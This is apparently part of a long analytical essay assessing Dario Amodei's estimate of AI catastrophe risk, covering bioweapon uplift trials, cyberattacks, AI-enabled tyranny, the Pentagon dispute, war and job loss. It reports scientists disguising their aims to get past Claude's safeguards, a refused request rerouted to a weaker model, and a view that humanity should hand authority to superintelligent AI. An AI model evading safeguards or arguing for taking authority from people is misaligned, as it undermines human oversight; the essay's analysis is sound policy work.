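Amodei doesn't say where "doubling or tripling" comes from. This trial is probably at least part of the basis, since 2.53 is about halfway between two and three. If so, "likelihood of success" overstates what the trial measured. It scored the quality of written plans, and every participant had at least one critical failure, so a plan could score much higher than another and still not work. Anthropic also uses a probabilistic model to estimate what such scores mean for real attacks, and Amodei's numbers may come from that model instead.

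The best evidence from laboratory work is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous content. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

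So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. But they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and over the eight weeks they came to believe less strongly that AI was helping them.

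AI seems to help novices more with computer-based tasks than with lab work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this trial with a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The difference matters because an attacker eventually has to do physical work, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

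It is unclear how big a barrier tacit knowledge is. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, though the tasks were fairly basic. In the larger trial, five people completed the sequence without AI, which also suggests that the barrier isn't absolute. If so, people need less help from AI, but AI can also more easily provide the help they still need.

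Newer models have done better in written tests. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already published work on. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. People using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged no plan to be both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed.

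These trials are small, and their conditions differ. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using its successor, so a difference of one failure may not mean much. Other developers' trials are also hard to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing two AI models as aids to a novice planner. It involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

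Anthropic has nevertheless become more worried. It now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model has crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it said its judgment about novel weapons was much less clear than before. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

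*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 results from September 2026, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But it criticizes the evidence because the judgment depends heavily on a few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and because Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of it.

Amodei's 2023 forecast looks roughly right about knowledge. Within about three years, Anthropic was treating its best models as able to meaningfully help someone with basic technical training. But he had warned that AI might fill in *all* the missing pieces, and none of these trials shows a novice completing the whole process with AI, even on paper.

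### Which attacks would be civilization-scale

Amodei sees "a serious risk of a major attack" when he adds up the chances over millions of people and a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". An attack at the lower end of that range might not count towards the figure, since civilization has survived disasters that killed millions, but the range could include one large enough to count.

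Anthropic says its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is close to Amodei's 2023 wording. For legal compliance, the company also counts risks of more than 50 deaths from a single incident, a number that one plane crash could exceed. A novel weapon of the CB-2 kind could well meet the first, stricter definition, but a known weapon of the CB-1 kind might or might not, depending on the agent and on how well governments responded.

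AI could also lead to several attacks. If it gave many people with the motive the ability to carry one out, there is no obvious reason why only one of them would do so. Amodei predicts that if lack of ability no longer held them back, a substantial number of less skilled people who want to kill would start to do so, as already happens with school shootings. A series of plagues, each killing millions, could break down medical care, trade and government when a single one would not. He doesn't develop this scenario, but it follows fairly naturally from his argument.

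Mirror life, his worst case, clearly meets the threshold. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. An organism built from the mirror-image versions might be indigestible to every enzyme on Earth. Amodei fears that it could then spread without limit and crowd out other life, "in the worst case even destroying all life on earth". Because that would be extinction, mirror life is the main reason to think that misuse for destruction adds anything to his estimate of that risk.

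According to a report published with a 2024 warning letter from a group of prominent scientists, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades". Amodei says there is substantial uncertainty about both their creation and their effects. A sufficiently powerful AI might speed up the work and help someone create them, but it would have to be far more capable than any model of January 2026. He calls such risks obscure but wants people to take them seriously because of the size of the consequences. This is no reason to think that mirror life makes up much of his 10–25 percent figure.

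The share of the 10–25 percent that comes from misuse for destruction is probably smaller than Amodei's probability of a major biological attack, because some major attacks would fall below the threshold. He has not published either number.

### Why it might not happen

Amodei says that sceptics argued in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google. He replies that Google never had certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were clearly helping with some steps. A 2023 experiment, which Anthropic acknowledges, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and those they wrote with only the internet. This is compatible with his claim, since help with a few steps may not improve a whole plan. But the sceptics were closer to the truth in 2023 than his reply suggests.

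Sceptics then argued, by his account, that models offered theory and couldn't help anyone acquire a weapon. His answer is the doubling or tripling, which is only as reliable as the trials behind it. Benchmarks are even weaker evidence, because most public multiple-choice tests in this area can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely knowledgeable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on them.

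Measures unrelated to AI could also stop an attack, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Amodei supports this requirement but notes that the United States doesn't have one, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have caught. He thinks defences such as vaccines would usually come too late, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organize the response.

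Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard anyone raise, is that the people who could carry out an attack may not want to. A biological weapon might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work would take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. Amodei also notes that styles of murder come and go like fads, with serial killers giving way to mass shooters without any change in technology. He would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become possible.

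Still, he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been patient. This is a good reply, but it shifts the threat from unskilled loners to patient, organized groups. AI was supposed to make the biggest difference for the loners, who are also the most likely to give up. An organized group may already have money and a few trained members, as Aum Shinrikyo did. AI might supply the expertise that Aum lacked, but there are far fewer such groups than angry individuals.

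The known cases so far involve neither. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report's five biological cases all involved scientists whose research could have supported weapons development, some with state funding or military ties (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic said the scientists had disguised the purpose of their work to get past its safeguards, but it was uncertain about their aims.

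Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme, since the same research can serve medicine or defence. If any of them was part of such a programme, it would be an attack by a state, which Amodei treats separately. The cases include no loners, but that isn't very reassuring, because Anthropic chose notable cases and probably wouldn't have included a clumsy request that Claude refused.

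When Claude refused a request, one of the groups sent it to another company's model with weaker safeguards. This supports Amodei's point that one careful company can't remove the danger. Classifiers have made up close to 5 percent of Anthropic's cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. Classifiers also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Amodei's figure presumably takes safeguards into account, so the risk depends on the least protected model that is capable enough to help.

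### Cyberattacks and the Mythos restriction

In January 2026, Amodei ranked biological attacks above cyberattacks as a danger, even though AI had already led cyberattacks but not biological ones. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a September 2025 campaign in which a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organizations, and succeeded in a few cases. Amodei expected such attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems. But he thought they were much less likely to kill people, "certainly not at the scale of biological attacks", and he saw at least some hope that defence could keep up with attack.

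Three months later, cyber risk led Anthropic to withhold a model from general release for the first time. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. The company said its scaling policy had not required the restriction. It rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards.

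The restriction is consistent with Amodei's ranking. It responded to how soon the harm might come, whereas he had ranked the two dangers mainly by how many people they could kill. It also fits his second reason for putting cyberattacks lower, because defenders who get the model first can repair software before attackers get similar tools. Nobody can immunize a population against an unknown disease in the same way.

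Anthropic has since addressed the two dangers together. Its general-release Fable models have safeguards against both. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the less restricted Mythos version through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives both cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as reasons for caution.

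What Amodei's argument about motive and ability describes has happened sooner with computers than with biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even lone individuals can now pose threats that were impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO carried. Cyberattacks are therefore the more immediate problem, but to count towards the figure, a cyberattack would have to do far more than steal data or money. For example, it could shut down power and water across many countries for long enough to kill huge numbers of people. Amodei has not withdrawn his view that biology is the likelier route to deaths on that scale.

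## Governments, companies or factions seizing power

The third danger on Amodei's list, the misuse of AI to seize power, worries him more than destruction by small groups. Unlike in a takeover by misaligned AI, people stay in control of the AI, which may obey them perfectly.

When he considers who might seize power, Amodei looks at those who are already powerful or closest to the technology, because they would have to become strong enough to overcome everyone else. With bioweapons he worries instead about the large number of small actors, since even someone with little power can cause great destruction if the attack is hard to defend against.

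### How AI could make a tyranny last

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Amodei thinks this restrains even today's autocracies and that AI would remove the restraint. He worries most about four tools.

Fully autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI, with an even more powerful one coordinating them across the world. Such a force might defeat any army, and it could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. He mainly fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run the whole force without anyone else's cooperation.

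AI surveillance could replace informers and analysts. A sufficiently powerful system could probably break into any computer and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. Amodei hopes that defence can keep up with attack in cybersecurity, but he explains that this hope doesn't apply when one country's AI is far ahead of everyone else's.

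Someone seeking power could also use AI for propaganda. Amodei suggests that an AI agent that has known someone for years could essentially brainwash them into any ideology, and that this might work on "many (most?)" people. His evidence is that some people already fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that some people are susceptible, but they are weak evidence that most are.

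The last tool is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the German chancellor. It could advise a ruler on how best to use the other three tools, and it could devise new ones. Human advisers can do this too, but they can also object, resign or leak the plan.

Drones and surveillance support the argument about human cooperation best, because they do work that people could refuse to do. Propaganda fits it less well, because it persuades people to cooperate more than it removes the need for their cooperation. Together, the tools would block the usual ways a dictatorship ends, since there would be no soldiers to change sides and the ruler would know about every conspiracy.

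A foreign rival could still bring down a tyranny, but Amodei thinks this might not happen, because each generation of AI can help build the next, which may let the leader increase its lead. In a hypothetical example, a country needs 12 months to build its first generation of powerful AI, then 6 months for the second, 3 for the third and 1.5 for the fourth. A rival follows the same schedule but starts 6 months later. After 18 months, the leader has two generations and the rival has one. Four and a half months later, the leader has four and the rival still has one, even though the rival is still only 6 months behind.

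The example leaves out spying, copying and shortages of chips, which could help the rival or slow the leader. Amodei was less categorical in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said that the other side "is always catching up". On that view, a lead in AI gives a country a large military advantage for a limited period, and the lead becomes permanent only if the country uses that period to stop others from catching up.

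Amodei also described to Patel a more hopeful possibility, in which people under authoritarian governments each have an AI model that protects them from surveillance. He admitted that similar hopes for social media had failed. Patel pointed out that a regime like North Korea's might hold on to power with AI much worse than everyone else's. If so, a dictatorship could become permanent at home without winning the AI race.

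### Three outcomes

The worst outcome is that one power rules the world. Amodei thinks that if a single country's military owned the country of geniuses and nobody else had anything comparable, the result would be like a war between humans and mice. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A conqueror that also had the tools of repression could set up a "global totalitarian dictatorship", and he says preventing one should be among our highest priorities.

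A second possibility is a world of several autocracies, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government has powerful AI, so none can conquer the others, but their people don't have it and can't overthrow them. Amodei says preventing AI-enabled autocracy is important even if no single country takes over the world.

A democracy could also turn AI tools against its own citizens. Amodei wants democracies to have AI for their defence, but he compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Laws and norms normally stop a democracy from using its army and intelligence services against its citizens. AI tools take so few people to operate that a government might get around these safeguards, and Amodei says some of them are already eroding.

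Amodei treats all three as grave, but they may not all count towards the figure. At the end of the January essay, he writes that humanity could pass its test or "succumb to slavery and destruction", which treats tyranny, as well as mass death, as a way for civilization to fail. A world dictatorship would clearly count, and a world divided among autocracies that no one could overthrow very probably would too.

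It is less clear whether Amodei's figure includes tyranny within one country. He thinks that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China", a country of about 1.4 billion people. If that alone counted as a civilization-scale catastrophe, 25 percent would be surprisingly low, unless he expects measures such as chip controls to prevent it. It seems more likely that he counts tyranny only if it spreads across much of the world. A dictatorship in the United States would be a special case because the country leads in AI, so whoever seized power there might also be able to dominate the rest of the world.

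### Who might do it

Amodei judges actors by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He lists them "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. It is also an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, which has already used AI in repressing the Uyghurs. No other actor combines all of this, and he thinks the party has the clearest path to the nightmare he describes. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it.
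2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They have the best models and legitimate reasons to build military tools, so the danger is that they misuse what they need for defence.
3. Non-democratic countries with large datacentres. Most of them can't develop leading models, but a government could seize datacentres that foreign companies have built on its territory and run existing models there.
4. AI companies, including his own. They control datacentres, know the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do to set up an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

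Amodei ranks the four by severity and doesn't say how likely any of them is to try to seize power. His reason for putting companies last is somewhat at odds with his account of misaligned AI. If an AI could take over machines or build robots for itself, it could presumably do so for a chief executive, and a company's lack of an army would be less of an obstacle than he suggests.

He has since paid more attention to companies. In the June essay he recalls the East India Company, which took on some of the functions of a state, and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he conceded in August that AI by its nature tends to concentrate power, because models improve with more resources, which favours the developers who have the most. He thinks freely downloadable models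 help only a little, because they shift power to whoever has the most chips. He wants rules that limit the power of the leading AI companies, and cites courts as an example of an institution that can spread power out.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Amodei refused to let a democratic government use Anthropic's models without limits. Anthropic was already working closely with the American military. The Decoder describes a defence contract worth up to $200 million and the use of Claude in classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. Then the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic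 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", even where it is legal. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. In January he had said that recording every conversation in public places would probably be constitutional, and that AI could use the recordings to work out how loyal most citizens are.

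Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI isn't reliable enough to control them. He said they might prove critical for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. He also said that they lack the judgment of trained soldiers and need guardrails that don't exist yet, which is closer to his worry about tyranny. The June essay separates the two concerns better. In it, whether an autonomous weapon is an abuse depends mostly on whom the government aims it at and who can stop it. The essay proposes a ban on using these weapons against Americans but accepts that there is a case for using them against foreign enemies. It would also make the weapons answer to courts and legislation, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch.

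The administration responded by treating Anthropic as a security threat and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that Anthropic had received a letter on 4 March designating it a "supply chain risk". He says the government had never before applied that label to an American company. He repeated that military decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

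The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In August, Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that a federal judge had struck it down. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), that judge, Rita Lin in San Francisco, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

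Amodei kept both exceptions after the government had threatened him, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. His refusal is stronger evidence than an essay would be that he takes abuse by democracies seriously. It doesn't show that he expects the American government to seize power, or that he would count one surveillance programme as a catastrophe for civilization. The dispute also shows how awkward his position on companies is. Anthropic was acting as a check on the state, but an unelected private company that can decide which weapons a government may have is itself powerful.

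### War between states

Two countries could also fight a catastrophic war over AI even if neither wanted to rule the world. Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacentre. Amodei first answered that if AI favours attack over defence, the situation could be like the one with nuclear weapons but more dangerous, because "either side could easily destroy everything".

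He also worried that neither side would know whose AI would win. Countries are more likely to fight when they disagree about the odds, and he gave the example of two sides that each think they have a 90 percent chance of winning. A little arithmetic shows why this is dangerous. Suppose that two countries are in dispute over something worth 100 to each of them, and that a war would cost each side 20:

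expected gain from war = chance of winning × 100 − 20

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If both put their chances of winning at 50 percent, each expects to gain 30 from a war. An even split would give each 50, so both prefer to settle. If both put their chances at 90 percent, each expects to gain 70 from a war and won't settle for less. There is only 100 to divide, so no peaceful bargain satisfies them, even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. AI could make such mistakes more likely, because nobody has seen two AI systems of this kind fight and each country would keep its own system's abilities secret.

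Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear weapons would still deter great powers from attacking each other once powerful AI exists. The AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response. Even if the weapons still worked, the attacker might bet that the defender wouldn't use them, because it is unclear whether a government would start a nuclear war to stop a swarm of drones.

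He offers these as possibilities and accepts that they may all be infeasible. He recommends making nuclear forces more secure, though he says nobody can know which defences would work against an AI that doesn't exist yet. His doubts about deterrence point to two disasters. An attacker could conquer a country whose nuclear weapons AI had disabled, or a country that feared it was about to lose its weapons this way might use them while it still could. Amodei mentions in a footnote that disagreement about how well deterrence works could destabilize relations between nuclear powers, but he doesn't develop the point.

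### The security-dilemma objection

To deal with China, Amodei mainly proposes denying it advanced chips and the equipment to make them while building up AI in democracies. He compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay responding to his, argues that this approach makes war more likely.

The argument relies on the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. When one country arms itself for defence, others can't be sure of its intentions and arm themselves in turn. The first country sees its fears confirmed and arms further, and the two can end up in a war that neither wanted. The essay objects that Amodei never discusses this dilemma, and it warns of a world war in which both sides use AI. It argues instead for cooperation through international institutions such as the United Nations.

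It also objects that he confuses being autocratic with being aggressive. The essay argues that how a government treats its own people is an internal matter and doesn't by itself make the country a threat to others. This distinction is useful, but it answers only part of Amodei's case. He cares about repression inside China for the sake of the Chinese people, whether or not China threatens anyone else. He also thinks AI could give one country overwhelming power over the rest, and that country's peaceful record would then be a weak guarantee. The same reasoning gives China grounds to fear the United States.

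Amodei comes closest to replying in his interview with Patel, where he was answering a different critic. He said he wasn't proposing that whoever gets ahead should take charge. He expects a negotiation, open or tacit, about the rules of a world with powerful AI, and he wants democracies to hold "the stronger hand" in it. He also distanced himself from a passage in the January essay about autocracy becoming unacceptable once powerful AI exists, saying that he had been exploring the idea without necessarily endorsing it. He explained that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would make those governments take actions now that could lead to instability. This describes the security dilemma, though he didn't use the term, so he does understand the problem.

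He told Patel that democracies could still sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries while withholding chips and datacentres. In June he also proposed a coalition of democracies that other countries could join if they met its standards, such as rejecting AI-powered repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

These assurances would probably not reassure Beijing much, because the coalition's standards would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Amodei has also written that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which does not sound defensive. If, as he estimates, a three-year lead would leave an enemy's army as outmatched as swordsmen, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to act before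 the gap gets that wide, and a promise of fair negotiations afterwards is hard to believe.

Restraint by democracies alone, however, wouldn't remove the danger. Amodei argued in January that if they stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to enforce an agreement. The critical essay doesn't explain how the United Nations would enforce one either. The disagreement therefore depends on whether China would keep to a deal that others could check, and whether denying it chips makes such a deal harder to reach. Amodei's policy could well make Chinese domination less likely and war more likely, but he hasn't estimated either effect.

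### How firmly this belongs in the figure

The evidence that Amodei's figure covers these dangers is stronger for 2026 than for earlier years. He had long been concerned about misuse by governments. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he listed the use of AI models "by nation-states" among the things he and his co-founders had in mind when they started Anthropic. But he wasn't explaining a probability there, and the three tiers of risk he described in July 2023 included neither dictatorship nor war.

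People remember Amodei's October 2023 answer as covering misuse by nation states and conflict between them. If that is accurate, the figure has included both from the start, and war counts as a separate cause. The chapter titles from The Logan Bartlett Show don't confirm this or rule it out, because they mention neither states nor war.

The evidence that the September 2025 figure covers seizing power is weaker, because it rests on the phrase "security risks" in Windows Central's headline, which could mean national security or ordinary hacking. By January 2026, Amodei treated seizing power as a full category with its own section and wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". He let the range of 10 to 25 percent stand five months later, so it very probably includes this danger.

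War has a weaker claim to a place of its own, because the January essay treats it mostly as a way to conquer other countries. Anyone dividing up the figure also has to avoid counting the same event twice:

P(tyranny or war) = P(tyranny) + P(war) − P(both)

A war that ends in a world dictatorship counts as both war and tyranny. A nuclear exchange that leaves nobody in charge counts only as war, and a quiet takeover through surveillance and propaganda counts only as tyranny.

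## Job loss, concentrated wealth and a society that cannot cope

Economic disruption and indirect effects, the last two dangers on Amodei's list, could come from AI that works as intended and that people are glad to buy, with no hostile AI, terrorist or dictator involved. Whether his figure counts them is less certain than for the other dangers, because he calls them grave but has never clearly said they would be catastrophes on the scale of civilization.

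### Why he expects AI to be different

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He told Axios that in one very possible future, cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, but a fifth of people have no work. At the Axios summit that September, he said he couldn't be sure job losses would be that heavy, but thought such losses "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic needed to warn people, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate*. In January 2026 he agreed with his critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, which is consistent with a forecast that runs to about 2030.

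People who doubt such forecasts usually point to history, and Amodei accepts most of their argument. A machine normally takes over part of a job first. If it does 90 percent of the work, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, so each worker produces more and wages tend to rise. When machines do nearly all of a job, people move to other work. Some 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms, and almost all of their descendants found other jobs.

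Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path. One reason is speed. In two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He admits that speed alone only makes the transition more painful and doesn't prevent a recovery.

He also expects AI to match most or all human cognitive abilities. Farmers replaced by machines could move to factories because those machines couldn't do factory work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another. But AI is likely to disrupt all three at once, and it would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

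Another worry is that AI seems to match less able people first and then progressively more able ones. In programming it went from mediocre to strong to very strong. If other fields follow the same pattern, AI will first displace people with lower intellectual ability, which retraining can't easily change, and they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

Finally, AI companies look for gaps in a model's abilities and train the next model to fill them, often within months. This undermines the most important step in the farming story, because the worker's tenfold gain depends on a remaining 10 percent that the machine can't do. His argument for lasting unemployment therefore depends mainly on the breadth of AI's abilities and on companies filling the gaps.

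He answers the usual objections. Businesses may adopt AI slowly, but he has already allowed for that in his range of one to five years, and he expects start-ups to replace companies that are too slow. Physical work may last a little longer, until AI improves robots. He is less certain about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

Economists might also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Amodei thinks this breaks down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. If an AI can do an hour of a person's work for one cent, an employer would pay the person at most a cent for that hour, and hiring and supervising them would cost more than that. Even where the principle holds and people still have something to offer, they may not earn enough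 to live on.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei was more cautious about whether the losses would last. He saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, which he called "undesirable and dangerous". He feared that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He suggested paying employers to keep staff and insuring workers against lower wages, and said a basic income was one option if demand for labour fell permanently.

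### Whether mass unemployment is enough

The 10 to 20 percent unemployment Amodei forecasts would be awful, but probably not a civilization-scale catastrophe by itself. U.S. unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, when the economy had shrunk badly. Amodei expects the economy to grow very fast, so a government that chose to tax the gains could afford to support people. His longer-term view is more worrying, because he thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything, and he describes all his remedies as ways to buy time.

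Job loss could also make other catastrophes more likely. In the January essay, Amodei calls the effects on labour and wealth "grave problems in their own right", but adds that because of them, society may have to face the other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. Mass unemployment has contributed to catastrophe before, when it helped Hitler come to power in Germany.

This complicates any attempt to sort the figure by cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI-enabled tyranny is 10 percent in a calm society and 14 percent in one with mass unemployment, and that both societies are equally likely:

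P(tyranny) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 14% = 12%

Without the risk of mass unemployment, the total would be 10 percent instead of 12, so two of the points depend on job loss. Someone who sorted catastrophes by how they end would still put all 12 points under tyranny. Job loss can therefore contribute to Amodei's figure even if he doesn't count it as a catastrophe.

### Losing influence without a coup

Amodei treats the concentration of wealth as a separate problem from unemployment and inequality. He argues that democracy depends on the economy being unable to run without most of the population. If AI does the work, ordinary citizens lose that leverage, and a small, very rich group could control government policy through its influence, without having to seize power by force or cancel an election. He made a similar argument to Axios in 2025, saying that without this leverage "things become kind of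 scary".

Amodei illustrates how concentrated wealth has already become by comparing Elon Musk with John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of America's Gilded Age. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US GDP at the time. The same share in January 2026 would have been about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei concedes that a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow, so the two are not strictly comparable. The ratio still works as a rough benchmark because he calculates it the same way for both men.

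He then imagines AI and chip companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year. He starts from the total value of labour across the economy, about $60 trillion a year, and supposes that a company supplies labour at 20 percent of the human cost and has a quarter of the market:

$60 trillion × 20% × 25% = $3 trillion a year

At that level of revenue, Amodei imagines a valuation of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". Someone who owned a tenth of such a company would have $3 trillion, equal to around 10 percent of current US GDP, or five times Rockefeller's share. He worries about a concentration of wealth "that will break society", and he thinks the loss of democratic influence may already be starting. He points out that large technology companies have become reluctant to criticize the government, while the government opposes regulating AI.

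The weak point is the assumption that political influence depends on economic usefulness. Several governments funded by oil instead of their citizens' work are autocratic, which gives the assumption some support. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions might survive even if citizens lose their economic leverage. Amodei's own case for higher taxes also depends on those institutions surviving for a while. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", a threat that works only if ordinary people still have some power.

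If the loss of influence were permanent and worldwide, it would have much in common with the tyrannies that very probably belong in the figure. Amodei draws the parallel himself, calling it "another kind of disempowerment", alongside a takeover by AI and coercion by governments. The main difference is that voters could still use the law to stop it for a time.

### Indirect effects

Amodei gives three examples of how very fast progress could go wrong and says it would be easy to think of dozens more.

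The first is rapid progress in biology. People might live much longer, become more intelligent or radically alter their bodies. Attempts to make them smarter could also make them unstable or eager for power. He also finds the risks of "uploads" (human minds running as software) unsettling.

AI could also change people's lives through ordinary business and their own more or less free choices. Amodei wonders whether an AI could invent a religion and convert millions, or whether most people could become addicted to talking to AI. He also imagines people "puppeted" by a system that watches everything they do and tells them what to say and do. They might live "good" lives but lack freedom and pride in what they achieved.

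His third example is a loss of purpose in a world where machines are better at everything. He is fairly optimistic about this, because people still devote their lives to chess and mountaineering even though machines can outdo them. In June he wrote that meaning and agency matter more than income in the end, but that society has to work them out and policy can mostly just give it time to do so.

A loss of purpose is the hardest of these risks to count toward a 10–25 percent chance of catastrophe, because Amodei expects people to cope. Altered humans or a population controlled by AI could count in an extreme case, but he offers them as illustrations and doesn't say how likely they are.

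### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The puppeted life raises the question of whether Amodei would count a loss of control that people had chosen. That question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, on a view common inside Anthropic. According to Mills's sources, some employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI has proved better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

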